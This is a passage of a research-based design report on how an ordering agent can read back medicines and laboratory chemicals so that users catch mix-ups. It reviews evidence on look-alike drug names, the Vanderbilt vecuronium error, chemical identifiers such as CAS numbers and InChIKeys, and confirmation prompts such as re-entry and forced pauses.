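Showing the strength doesn't help the user tell two drugs apart when both come in the same strength, as hydroxyzine and hydralazine do. A matching "25 mg" may even do harm, because the user sees one correct detail and checks the rest less carefully. Tsuji and colleagues assumed something like this when they scored similarity, counting an identical strength as one more shared letter.

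Pharmacists are best placed to judge a strength because they know which ones exist. Prescribers know the usual strengths of drugs they order often but may not know what to expect for a new one. Patients can compare the strength with the one on their box, unless the doctor has just changed the dose. These are inferences from what each group knows, and nobody seems to have measured how often an odd strength leads someone to discover that the drug is wrong.

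A strength read aloud can be misheard. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a case in which a doctor telephoned an order for 15 mg of hydralazine and the nurse gave 50 mg. The patient's heart raced and their blood pressure dropped sharply. "Fifteen" and "fifty" differ mainly in a weak final syllable, so saying the digits singly, as "one five" or "five zero", makes them easier to tell apart. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention recommends saying the number both ways, as in "fifty milligrams, five zero milligrams".

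The same article describes a worse mishearing, which turned a premature baby's 5 mg dose of the antibiotic gentamicin into 500 mg. A supervisor collected seven adult vials to make up the dose, and neither of the two nurses who prepared and gave it objected. The baby's kidneys kept working normally. The advisory recommends stating a child's dose per kilogram as well as in total, and an agent could easily calculate and display the per-kilogram figure.

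The agent could also show how many tablets or vials the dose requires. The Japanese staff were better at catching wrong counts than wrong drugs or strengths, and a tired nurse might notice that "seven vials" is odd for a newborn but miss the problem with "500 mg". The agent should still give the dose by weight. According to the advisory, orders given only as a number of tablets have caused serious harm because many drugs come in several strengths.

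### How often class and purpose tell two drugs apart

Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues report that, of the 33 FDA pairs, 24 (73%) differed in class, 25 (76%) in the general health problem and 26 (79%) in the full approved use. Their table of pairs marks only 22 as differing in class, and that count may be too high because it includes nicardipine and nifedipine, which are both calcium channel blockers. Some pairs differed in purpose but not in class. For example, dopamine and dobutamine are both heart stimulants, but their approved uses differ.

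Seven pairs had the same class and overlapping uses, so none of the fields in the study separated them:

- daunorubicin and doxorubicin
- vinblastine and vincristine
- Taxol and Taxotere
- glipizide and glyburide
- tolazamide and tolbutamide
- prednisone and prednisolone
- sulfadiazine and sulfisoxazole

The first three pairs are cancer drugs, and mixing them up can kill. A read-back that shows "chemotherapy" beside vincristine falsely reassures a doctor who meant vinblastine. Showing the dose is more useful here, since the usual dose of vincristine is much smaller than that of vinblastine. Both the coordinating council and the Pennsylvania advisory would ban spoken orders for chemotherapy, and an agent that works by voice should probably follow that advice.

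Cheng, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Using drug knowledgebase information to distinguish between look-alike-sound-alike drugs*, repeated the comparison on 278 pairs from ISMP's list of confused names. The two drugs' purposes did not overlap in 59% of pairs, overlapped partially in 21% and overlapped completely in 20%. Nearly half of the complete overlaps were versions of one drug taken the same way, such as Adderall and Adderall XR, so the read-back for those pairs has to show the release type.

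These studies compared lists, and no doctor or patient took part. Even when two drugs have different purposes in the database, showing the purpose may not help much if a drug has many uses. The FDA labels listed 77 uses for prednisone and 14 for hydroxyzine. If the agent shows only the first use listed, a patient who takes propranolol for migraine may see "high blood pressure" and reject the right drug. The agent can avoid this by showing the few most common uses beside the reason the user gave.

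Prescribers can judge whether a stated purpose is right because they have just decided what to treat. Patients usually know what a medicine is for, even when they can't pronounce its name, but many won't know what a beta blocker is. Larmené-Beld and colleagues describe an experiment in which symbols for a medicine's purpose helped older patients identify labels from two feet away. A pharmacist knows the class from the name but often doesn't know why the doctor chose the drug. To protect privacy, an agent shouldn't say "for HIV" aloud from a phone in a waiting room. The coordinating council also makes an exception to stating the purpose when the prescriber considers disclosure inappropriate.

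### Alerts that asked for a diagnosis

*Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors during Computerized Entry* (Galanter, Bryson and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence that showing a medicine's purpose catches real mistakes. The University of Illinois hospital in Chicago had added alerts to its ordering software to improve patients' records. If a doctor ordered a drug covered by the alerts and the patient's problem list included no condition it treats, the software suggested one or more diagnoses. The doctor could add a diagnosis, click "OK" to ignore the alert, or cancel the order.

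Between April 2006 and February 2012, the alert appeared 127,458 times, for 54,499 patients. The researchers suspected that it also made doctors notice when they had picked the wrong drug, and they searched the logs for traces of this. They counted an interception only if it met four conditions:

- the doctor started an order, saw the alert and did not complete the order
- within five minutes, the same doctor ordered a different drug for the same patient
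- the two names scored at least 0.40 on standard measures of similar spelling and sound
- two clinicians, working separately, found no plausible reason in the patient's chart for the first drug

Doctors abandoned 2,410 orders after an alert. A program found that 731 of these met the first three conditions, and the clinicians confirmed 176 of those as interceptions, or one for every 724 alerts.

One pair accounted for 100 of the 176 errors. Doctors had ordered fluticasone, presumably the inhaler for asthma, when they wanted the nasal spray for allergies. Both products have the same ingredient and class, so this was an error of form that purpose happened to reveal. The next most common errors were ordering metoprolol instead of metoclopramide (16), hydralazine instead of diphenhydramine (6) and nitroprusside instead of nitroglycerin (6). Without the main fluticasone pair, the rate falls to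 about 0.6 per 1,000 alerts. Nitroprusside is rarely used and triggered the alert only 19 times, but six of those orders were mistakes, so an agent has good reason to question a rare drug that resembles a common one.

Only three of the 39 pairs appeared on the most widely used list of confusable names. Pairs whose names began with the same three letters accounted for 81% of the errors, which suggests that many doctors typed the beginning of a name and picked the wrong entry. A designer who relies only on a published list to anticipate mix-ups will miss most of those that doctors make.

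The catch rate can't be calculated from these figures, because the number of errors that got past the alert is unknown. A doctor who clicked "OK" and sent the wrong drug left no sign of the error in the log. The usual rate of about one wrong-drug error per 1,000 orders doesn't apply here, because the alert appeared only when the chart contained no matching diagnosis, and wrong orders are more common in that group. At the usual rate, the 127,458 orders would have contained about 127 errors, fewer than the 176 the alerts intercepted. Some of the 176 might also have come to light without an alert, but there was no comparison group to show how many.

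For the same reason, Galanter and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the differences between groups. The odds of an interception in the emergency department were less than a third of those on the wards. Doctors in the emergency department may have made fewer mistakes or been too rushed to notice them.

The study also doesn't show whether doctors caught their errors because of the diagnosis or because of the interruption. The researchers describe the alert as a "time out" in which the doctor looks again at the patient, the drug and the diagnosis, but they didn't watch or interview anyone. The same alerts also intercepted orders for the wrong patient, about once in every 4,000 alerts, which fits either explanation. Nearly all the confused drugs treat different conditions, but that doesn't settle the question because of how the researchers selected errors. A mix-up between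 two drugs for the same condition would have failed their fourth test, since the chart would have contained a plausible reason for the first drug. They would therefore have excluded such errors even if a pause alone had caught them.

A read-back is likely to show a purpose rather than ask for one. Showing "for high blood pressure" beside the name should catch similar errors if the alert's content made doctors notice theirs, but it may catch very few if the pause did, because the user can approve a line of text in half a second. Some doctors may also have accepted a suggested diagnosis just to get past the alert, adding a false condition to the patient's record along with the wrong drug. The study has no count of these cases.

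### Vecuronium taken for Versed

A fatal error at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville shows how many fields a person can overlook. The fullest account is a federal inspection report, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018).

On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old patient recovering from a brain haemorrhage went for a scan and asked for something to calm her claustrophobia. A doctor ordered up to 2 mg of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam. The order was in the system at 2:47 pm and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. A nurse from the intensive care unit went to fetch the drug from an automated cabinet, explaining something to a trainee as she worked.

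The nurse opened the patient's list of approved medicines, typed "VE" and found nothing. According to PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, the cabinet searched by generic name unless the user changed a setting, so it listed the drug under M for midazolam. She then used an override, which lets staff take out drugs that a pharmacist has not yet approved for the patient. She typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing.

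The cabinet displayed the generic name vecuronium, a notice that the drug wasn't on the patient's list, and a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders. The vial showed the name again, with a strength of 10 mg, and its red cap read "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT". The contents were a powder that the nurse had to mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes ready to inject. She read the mixing instructions on the back of the vial but told inspectors that she did not check the name again, and she wrote "Versed" on the bag.

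The scanning area did not yet have barcode scanners, which might have caught the error. The nurse left after giving the injection, and nobody monitored the patient's breathing. A staff member found her unresponsive, and the call for help went out at 3:29 pm. She died early the next morning. The patient's own nurse had discovered the mistake when he looked at the vial, within about 15 minutes of being handed the bag.

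The name and form were wrong, the strength was unexpected, and the drug's class was printed in capitals on the cap. A trained nurse had all of this in front of her and still believed she was holding Versed. The two messages on the cabinet's screen were about permission and urgency, and neither gave her a reason to doubt the drug. Nurses who often use overrides presumably also see such messages when they have the right drug.

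Displaying both brand and generic names would have helped most at the start. If the cabinet had also searched brand names, the first search for "VE" would have found midazolam (Versed), and there would have been no reason to override. An agent should search both kinds of name before it concludes that a drug is missing. It could also have shown the request beside the record, as "Versed, a sedative" and "vecuronium, stops breathing". A user who read both would be unlikely to miss the difference, but the cap carried nearly the same warning and did not prevent the error.

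### Which fields to put first for each user

Every read-back has to include the medicine's name. The order below is a guide to which fields should be most prominent when the screen is small or the agent is speaking.

| User | Order of fields | What researchers have measured | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | Purpose, both names, strength, class | Purpose separates 79% of the FDA pairs; doctors stopped 176 name errors after alerts about diagnosis | That showing a purpose works as well as asking for one |
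| Pharmacist | Both names, strength, purpose, class | Missed 9.2% of errors with similar names and 9.7% of strength errors | That purpose helps less because pharmacists often don't know it |
| Nurse | Purpose, both names, strength, class | Missed 20.9% of errors with similar names and 15.8% of strength errors | That a purpose would make up for the weakness with names |
| Patient | Purpose, name on the box at home, strength on the box, class | Tall man letters helped consumers notice changed names; symbols for purpose helped older patients identify labels | The whole order |

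No study has compared how many wrong drugs the same people catch with each of these fields, so the order is based mostly on what each user is likely to know. Class comes last because purpose distinguishes slightly more pairs of drugs and takes less training to understand. Class should move up when it identifies the danger, as with a drug that causes paralysis.

The most likely mix-up can also change which details come first. If the doubt is between glipizide and glyburide, the readback can omit the purpose, because both treat type 2 diabetes. The space is better used to show both names with the differing letters in bold.

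## Showing a chemical's formula, structure drawing or registry number

Stating the purpose helps users tell apart many confusable medicines, but it rarely helps with laboratory chemicals. Chemists use both 1-propanol and 2-propanol as solvents, so adding "solvent" to the read-back would not reveal that the agent had chosen the wrong one. The usual alternatives are a formula, a structure drawing or an identifying code. The table compares the formulas and codes for the two propanols.

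| Display | 1-propanol | 2-propanol |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | C₃H₈O | C₃H₈O |
| Formula weight | 60.1 | 60.1 |
| Condensed formula | CH₃CH₂CH₂OH | CH₃CH(OH)CH₃ |
| CAS number | 71-23-8 | 67-63-0 |
| InChIKey | BDERNNFJNOPAEC-UHFFFAOYSA-N | KFZMGEQAYNKOFM-UHFFFAOYSA-N |

### What a formula leaves out

A molecular formula gives the number of atoms of each element but not how they connect. Substances with the same formula but different arrangements of atoms are isomers. For example, C₃H₈O is the formula for both propanols and for ethyl methyl ether, which is a gas at room temperature.

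A condensed formula writes out the groups of atoms in order, so it distinguishes 1-propanol from 2-propanol. It takes little extra space and works in a read-back for any small organic molecule. For a molecule with several rings or branches, a condensed formula is hard to follow and a drawing works better.

Molecular formulas are more useful for simple salts, because few common salts share one. However, the formulas for sodium nitrite (NaNO₂) and sodium nitrate (NaNO₃) differ only in a subscript, which is often the smallest character on the screen. The display can enlarge the subscript or add the formula weight, which is 69.0 for the nitrite and 85.0 for the nitrate.

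### Reading and comparing structure drawings

A structure drawing shows which atoms connect to which. In the style organic chemists use most, lines stand for bonds, each corner or loose end is a carbon atom, and most hydrogen atoms don't appear. 1-propanol is a zigzag with OH at one end, and 2-propanol is a V with OH attached at the point. A chemist would see that difference at once, but could miss an extra carbon atom in a large molecule, where it adds only one short line.

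Some molecules also come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. One form of carvone, a flavouring, smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Chemists draw a solid wedge for a bond that points towards the viewer and a dashed wedge for one that points away. The drawings of the two carvones can be identical except for whether one wedge is solid or dashed. If the record doesn't specify the form, the software draws a plain line, which fits both.

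Chemists often rotate one drawing in their heads to decide whether two unfamiliar drawings show the same molecule, according to *Situating space*. Students find this difficult. In *Examining the relationship between 2D diagrammatic conventions and students' success*, Olimpo, Kumi and colleagues (2014) gave 49 organic chemistry students a drawing and five possible matches in another style. The wrong options included the mirror image and molecules with some groups swapped. Students did significantly better when the correct option showed the molecule in the same pose than when part of it was rotated. Students in an earlier study cited in the paper made errors of this kind in up to 76% of cases, depending on the task.

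That figure can't be used as the miss rate for read-backs. The students were converting one style of drawing into another, which is harder than comparing two drawings in the same style, and practising chemists have had far more training. But the effect of rotation suggests showing the user's structure and the retrieved one in the same style and orientation, which software can easily do if the user's protocol contains a structure.

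*Visual chunking as a strategy for spatial thinking in STEM* (Stieff, Werner and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people notice when atoms in a picture of a molecule change colour. Chemistry students and people with no chemistry training both spotted changes better inside a standard group of atoms, such as OH, than outside one. Flat and three-dimensional pictures gave similar results, so a designer has little reason to expect a three-dimensional model to help. The study tested changes of colour rather than structure, and nobody seems to have measured how often chemists notice the wrong structure in an order.

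Software can make the comparison instead. *Jmol SMILES and Jmol SMARTS* describes a procedure that compares the molecular weights of two structures, then checks whether the structures match exactly. If they don't, it checks whether they match when it ignores the three-dimensional arrangement of their atoms, and then whether one matches the mirror image of the other. The procedure would label the propanols as isomers with different connections and the carvones as mirror images. An agent could write that result beside the drawing, for example "mirror image of the compound in your protocol". If the user has typed only "carvone", there is no structure to compare, and the agent has to ask which form they want.

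### What an InChIKey and a CAS number contain

To make an InChIKey, software first writes the structure as a line of text called an InChI, with separate layers for the atoms and their bonds, the electric charge, the three-dimensional arrangement and any unusual isotopes. A mathematical function then scrambles this text into 27 characters, however large the molecule. The InChIKey for spearmint carvone is ULDHMXUKGWMISQ-SECBINFHSA-N.

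The first 14 letters encode how the atoms connect. The next eight encode the remaining details, including which mirror image the molecule is. The S marks a standard key, the A gives the version, and the final N means the structure has no added or missing protons.

InChI Trust's *What is InChI?* states that the InChIKey is not designed for people to understand. The scrambling gives even similar molecules unrelated codes. For example, the first blocks of the keys for the two propanols differ in every position. A chemist therefore can't tell from the key whether a molecule is an alcohol or an acid, and has to look it up in a database.

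The end of the key is particularly uninformative. Open Babel's *InChIKey (inchikey)* gives WETWJCDKMRHUPV-UHFFFAOYSA-N for acetyl chloride, which reacts violently with water. The keys for naphthalene, methane and both propanols end in the same 12 characters, because none of these chemicals has details to encode beyond those in the first part of the key. Mirror-image molecules share that first part. The key for caraway carvone, ULDHMXUKGWMISQ-VIFPVBQESA-N, differs from the key for its mirror image, spearmint carvone, by only eight letters in the middle.

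A CAS number has no chemical meaning either. Wikipedia's *CAS Registry Number* explains that the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns the numbers in sequence. Similar substances registered together can therefore have adjacent numbers. Sodium nitrate is 7631-99-4 and sodium nitrite is 7632-00-0, which are consecutive without the last digit.

That last digit is the check digit. The rule that Wambaugh describes in *Test the check digit of a CAS number to confirm validity* works out as follows for the propanols:

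- 71-23-8: 3×1 + 2×2 + 1×3 + 7×4 = 38, so the check digit is 8
- 67-63-0: 3×1 + 6×2 + 7×3 + 6×4 = 60, so the check digit is 0

Both numbers pass, so the check would not reveal that the agent had retrieved one propanol instead of the other.

The check digit catches most typing slips, including 34 of the 36 ways to get one of the first four digits of 71-23-8 wrong. If someone types 71-28-8 instead, the total is 43 and the check digit should be 3, so the software can reject the number. The check misses 71-73-8, which belongs to thiopental sodium, an anaesthetic. The rule doubles the third digit, so changing it from 2 to 7 adds ten to the total and leaves the total's last digit the same.

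### What people miss when they compare codes

No published test seems to show how well people compare CAS numbers or InChIKeys. The nearest evidence comes from key fingerprints, codes that users of encrypted messaging compare to check that nobody is intercepting their messages. Like an InChIKey, a fingerprint is a scrambled summary with no meaning in itself. Signal and WhatsApp show it as 60 digits.

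In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) asked 162 people whether pairs of numbers matched. Each person saw 20 pairs, all 20, 40 or 60 digits long. Twelve pairs were identical, four were completely different, and four differed only in one block of five digits just after the midpoint.

*An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations* (Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues, 2016) compared code formats rather than lengths. Each of the 1,047 participants checked 40 codes on a business card against codes on a phone. Four of the 40 were near matches with the same beginning and end.

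Bank customers face a similar task when a text message shows a payment's details and a code to approve it. In *Display Security for Online Transactions* (2010), Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang summarize their earlier experiment, in which some messages contained an altered account number.

| Code | What differed | Wrong codes accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | One block of five | 13.2% | Turner and colleagues |
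| 40 digits | One block of five | 30.9% | Turner and colleagues |
| 60 digits | One block of five | 43.5% | Turner and colleagues |
| Digits and the letters A to F | Characters in the middle | 10.4% | Dechand and colleagues |
| Digits only | Digits in the middle | 6.3% | Dechand and colleagues |
| Invented sentences | Some of the words | 3.0% | Dechand and colleagues |
| Bank account number | Half the digits | 21% | Alzomai and colleagues |
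| Bank account number | One digit in eight | 61% | Alzomai and colleagues |

People missed more than three times as many near matches with 60 digits as with 20. The altered block was also a smaller part of the longer number, so length may not explain the whole increase. Much of the increase came from 17 of the 54 people in the 60-digit group, who accepted all four near matches and made 68 of the group's 94 errors. These 17 had all rejected the completely different pairs, so they were probably comparing only part of each number.

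Eye-tracking research cited by Turner and colleagues found that people look most closely at the start of a string and less closely as they go on. Other researchers suspect that people concentrate on both ends. A user can reject a number after finding one wrong digit but must check every digit to accept it safely. In the 60-digit group, the median time was 3.4 seconds for a completely different pair and 10.7 seconds for an identical one. Correct read-backs therefore take the most work to check, and a hurried user can save time by stopping early.

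Sentences did best in Dechand's test, presumably because changing a word also changes the meaning. But the researchers changed whole words and told participants not to look for spelling mistakes. Chemical names are harder to compare, since "nitrite" and "nitrate" differ by one letter.

*Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?* reports an even wider range. Across eight formats, including pictures, its 661 participants mistook near matches for exact ones 6% of the time in the best arrangement and 72% in the worst.

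In a pilot study, Dechand and colleagues found that people who met near matches often became more alert and caught many more of them. Near matches made up one in ten codes in their main study and one in five pairs in Turner's. Wrong records should be much rarer with a real agent, so its users may be less watchful.

Many people don't compare the codes at all. Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch (2017), in *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking*, report that 28% of participants used the bank's code without checking the amount or the account number. Haupert and Gabert (2019), in *Where to Look for What You See Is What You Sign*, asked 100 online banking customers to pay two invoices. During the second payment, the researchers secretly replaced the account number and showed the false one on the confirmation page. Most customers did not verify their payments, and many used the false details on the screen,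 rather than the invoice, as their reference.

A chemist could easily make the mistake of comparing the CAS number in the read-back with the one in the agent's draft order. Both come from the same record, so they will match even if the record is wrong. The read-back should name an independent reference, for example "compare with the number in your protocol".

Shortening a code makes it easier to mistake for another. Many digital wallets for the Ethereum payment network display only the first and last few characters of an address. Scammers generate addresses that share those characters with one the victim knows, then send the victim a tiny payment so that the false address appears in the victim's payment history. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,209 mistaken transfers between November 2022 and May 2025, worth about $166 million. One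 victim lost about $70 million to an address with the same first four and last six characters as the right one.

An agent that displays an InChIKey should show all of it. If an interface shortened the keys, the two mirror-image forms of carvone could both appear as "ULDH…SA-N".

In other ways, chemical codes are easier to compare than these tests suggest. Two unrelated substances usually have mostly different codes, and a CAS number has at most ten digits. In a study of 30 people that Turner and colleagues summarize, nobody accepted a wrong six-digit code. Close pairs, such as sodium nitrite and sodium nitrate, still need care.

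The bigger difficulty is that the user needs a second code to compare with the one shown. Participants in the fingerprint studies had both codes in front of them and no other task, but someone who asks for "2-propanol" may never have seen its CAS number.

### Salt, water, concentration, purity and grade

These codes identify a substance, but the user is ordering a product, and several products can share a code. Salt and water content cause the fewest problems, because a complete formula, drawing or InChIKey includes them. Copper sulfate crystals, for example, are CuSO₄·5H₂O. Their CAS number (7758-99-8) differs from the dry powder's (7758-98-7) by only two digits, and some safety lists use the powder's number for both. Writing "pentahydrate" or "anhydrous" (without water) beside the name is safer.

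None of the codes specifies concentration. Hydrogen peroxide has the registry number 7722-84-1 whether the bottle contains a 3% antiseptic or a 30% solution that burns skin. If a protocol calls for 10 mL of the 3% solution and the robot dispenses the 30% solution, the vial receives about ten times the intended amount of peroxide, even though the name, formula, drawing and both codes in the read-back were correct.

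The units need as much care as the number. Shops sell some hydrogen peroxide as "20 volume", which means about 6%, but an agent could misread this as 20%. Percentages can refer to weight or volume, so the display should state which. It should also keep the user's unit beside any conversion, as in "30% by weight, about 9.8 moles per litre".

Purity affects how much material to weigh out. The 94 mg of lithium tetrafluoroborate in the AutoLabs example assumes a pure salt. At 90% purity, the robot would need about 104 mg to supply the same amount of the salt. Two bottles marked 99% may also contain different impurities. For lithium hexafluorophosphate, water matters most because it breaks the salt down, so a chemist may need a product with a stated limit on water.

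A product's grade indicates which specification it meets. "ACS" and "USP" refer to published American standards for reagents and medicines, but "technical" can mean different things at different suppliers. The read-back should therefore give the grade, the purity and any limit that matters for the experiment. Some solvents are sold both with and without a stabilizer under the same CAS number, so the user may need to choose.

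Users often leave out the concentration or grade, and the agent fills it in from a past order or the first item in a catalogue. The read-back should mark these details as additions, just as it should for an added salt or form. How often people notice a wrong concentration or grade is unknown. The closest figure in the hospital studies comes from the Japanese nurses, who missed 15.8% of wrong strengths.

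### Which display suits a chemist, a purchasing clerk or a program

The agent should show a trained chemist a structure drawing for an organic compound or a formula for a simple salt, along with the full name, concentration and grade. If the chemical is most likely to be confused with its mirror image or another isomer, the agent should also state the difference in words, because a small mark in a drawing is easy to overlook. For 2-propanol, a single line is enough: "2-propanol (isopropyl alcohol), CH₃CH(OH)CH₃, 99.5%, HPLC grade, 2.5 litres". HPLC grade is a purity level for analytical instruments. Codes such as the registry number can go below in smaller type for reference.

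A purchasing clerk may not be able to read a structure drawing, and showing one could make it seem that someone has checked the structure when nobody has. The clerk can compare the name, CAS number, concentration, grade and pack size with the chemist's written request. The supplier's catalogue number is also useful because it usually identifies one product, often down to the pack size. If the request has neither a CAS number nor a catalogue number, the clerk has no independent code to compare and should check with the chemist.

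Comparing InChIKeys is best left to software, which can check all 27 characters reliably. The software can first test the CAS number's check digit, then confirm that the number and the InChIKey belong to the same record, and finally convert the units and compare concentration and purity numerically. If the InChIKeys in a protocol and a record share the first block but differ in the second, the atoms connect in the same way, but the mirror-image form or an isotope may differ. The agent should describe that difference to the chemist in words instead of showing the two InChIKeys.

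## Choosing the reply the user must give

A user can approve even a well-designed read-back without reading it, so the designer also has to decide what the user must do before the agent acts. The least demanding option is for the agent to show the record and proceed unless somebody objects. More demanding options require the user to click once, click after a forced pause, choose between two records, type a detail, or answer a question such as what the drug is for. The most demanding option is to have a second person check the order.

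No published trial seems to compare how well these replies prevent mix-ups of drugs or chemicals. The strongest evidence concerns a different error, ordering something for the wrong patient. This often happens when a doctor is interrupted and then goes back to the wrong record. Researchers estimate the rate of these errors by counting orders that a doctor soon cancels and then places for another patient.

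### Showing something without requiring a reply

In 2018 a Boston emergency department began a campaign to photograph patients at registration, so that their faces would appear at the top of their electronic records without doctors having to click anything. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, analysed 2.6 million orders and found 186 wrong-patient orders per 100,000 when the record had no photograph and 133 when it had one. After they adjusted for differences such as how ill the patients were, the odds of an error were 43% lower with a photograph. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds in three children's hospitals.

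Neither study assigned photographs at random. In Boston, the sickest patients were less likely to have one, and the reduction was only 28% before adjustment, so its size depends on how well the researchers accounted for such differences. *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes plans for a randomized trial. National guidance already strongly recommends photographs, but the summary of it in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) has no separate recommendation for making doctors retype a patient's details.

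Clearer names can help too. Columbia University's *Our Impact* describes a 50-bed newborn unit that replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" with names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". The odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%, although this was only a before-and-after comparison.

Photographs probably work because people recognize a familiar face without trying. Few substances are as easy to recognize. A picture of a tablet might help a patient who takes it every morning, as long as the pharmacy hasn't changed manufacturers. But many doctors never see the tablets they prescribe, and a chemist can't tell one white powder from another in a photograph. The reminders at the Shanghai hospital, which let doctors carry on without responding, held back fewer than 1% of flagged prescriptions. Displaying the record without requiring a reply therefore suits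 orders that show no sign of trouble and can still be canceled by the user.

### One click compared with typing the details again

Re-entry means making the user type or select an identifying detail again instead of clicking to confirm it. *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* (Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomized trial that compared re-entry with a single click. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions by 4,028 doctors and other staff from December 2010 to June 2011. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) reports that these sessions included about 3.3 million orders.

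| Group | What the doctor had to do before ordering | Odds of a wrong-patient order | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | Baseline | |
| One click | Look at the patient's name, sex and age, and click to confirm | 16% lower | 2% to 28% lower |
| Re-entry | Enter the patient's initials, sex and age | 41% lower | 29% to 50% lower |

The random assignment makes it likely that the prompts caused these differences. The single click may have had very little effect, since the bottom of its range is close to zero. Before the trial, doctors placed about 58 wrong-patient orders in every 100,000. At that rate, a click would prevent about 9 of the 58 and re-entry about 24, so more than half would remain with either prompt.

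### A forced pause

In *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015) studied a screen that five New York emergency departments added at the start of each ordering session. According to The Hospitalist, it showed the patient's full name, birth date and record number. Doctors had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the details and continue.

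Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. Two years later the rate was still 24.8% lower than before the change, so the screen kept most of its effect even after doctors had seen it many times. They looked at it for 4.2 seconds on average, and for 4.9 seconds when they reported having the wrong patient.

The 30% reduction falls between Adelman's results for a click and for re-entry, which suggests that a pause makes a click more effective. But the comparison is only rough, because Green and colleagues did not randomize doctors and because wrong-patient orders were over three times as common in their departments as in Adelman's hospitals.

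Gould, Cox and colleagues note in *Now Check Your Input* that people are poor at spotting their own typing errors, even when told to check. In their laboratory experiment, a forced pause before confirming made people more likely to check, and longer pauses worked better. But according to the paper's full title, longer pauses also encourage people to switch to another task, so a doctor who has to wait ten seconds may open another patient's record.

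### Why re-entry may work

A doctor who has to type a patient's initials and age must recall which patient they meant to treat, and may then notice that the wrong record is open. If they don't, the software can compare the typed details with the record and stop if they don't match. If the doctor only has to click, the software has nothing to compare, so the error is caught only if the doctor notices it.

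Adelman's trial can't show how much of the benefit came from recalling the details, because re-entry also made doctors stop for longer. It added 6.6 seconds to each session, according to *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016). The article also describes a Bronx hospital that made doctors enter a patient's initials and birth year. Wrong-patient orders in its emergency department fell from about six a week to four, but the test lasted only eight weeks and had no control group. Doctors there said the prompt made them realize they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so the interruption alone may have been enough for some of them.

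Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues compared several replies in one online experiment in *Your Attention Please* (2013). Participants repeatedly dismissed the same dialog box for about two and a half minutes or, in some groups, until they had seen it 22 times. Then a line of text that had been useless changed to an instruction to press "No" and finish early. The first time the instruction appeared, 14% of people with an ordinary dialog followed it, compared with 59% when an animation highlighted the line and a short delay blocked the "Yes" button, and 74% when people had to retype the line.

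Most of the improvement therefore came without any typing. The task was artificial, and people who found the delays annoying had more reason to try "No". Still, the ranking matches the hospital results. In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues repeated the experiment, showing people the dialog either a few times or many times. With an ordinary dialog, the share of people who responded to the change was two-thirds lower after many showings than after a few. It did not fall for the two designs that made people interact with the text, which is the best evidence that re-entry resists confirmation fatigue.

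### How re-entry fails

Re-entry is much weaker if the answer is on the screen, because the user can copy it without thinking about what they meant. If an agent shows "clonazepam" and asks the user to type the drug's name, a doctor who wanted clonidine can type "clonazepam" and pass the check.

In another of their 2013 experiments, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people a fake installation window with the publisher's name misspelled as "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary version of the window, 53 of 87 people installed the software, compared with 31 of 96 when they had to retype the publisher's name first. Eight of these 31 could not pick the false name from a list soon afterwards. The other 23 recognized it but had installed the software anyway.

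Retyping can also put people off a legitimate action. When a game made a harmless request to store a cookie, 57% of people approved it in an ordinary window, but only 23% (7 of 30) did when they had to retype the request. A doctor can't abandon a prescription as easily but can look for a way around retyping. Weatherford and colleagues report that some hospitals limited doctors to one open patient record at a time, and doctors responded by borrowing colleagues' logins or giving spoken orders. A spoken order to a nurse would bypass the agent's read-back.

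The software must also distinguish typing errors from real mismatches. The Bronx hospital let doctors correct a first wrong entry and blocked the order after a second. During testing, a fault locked doctors out of ordering for that patient for the rest of the visit, which could be dangerous in an emergency. With drugs, the software should first check whether the typed text matches a different product. If the record is for clonazepam and the user types "clonidine", the agent has probably looked up the wrong drug and should search again instead of asking the user to correct the spelling.

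### What a few seconds add up to

Confirming 10,000 orders at 4.2 seconds each takes 11 hours and 40 minutes, while re-entry at 6.6 seconds each takes 18 hours and 20 minutes. Staff in the Bronx who knew the system needed only 4.0 seconds for re-entry, so practice may remove much of the difference.

Green and colleagues calculated that their screen took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each wrong-patient order it prevented. In the title of an accompanying editorial, Robert Wears pointed out that the "few seconds" would recur at least 130 million times a year. At 4.2 seconds each, that is about 152,000 hours a year.

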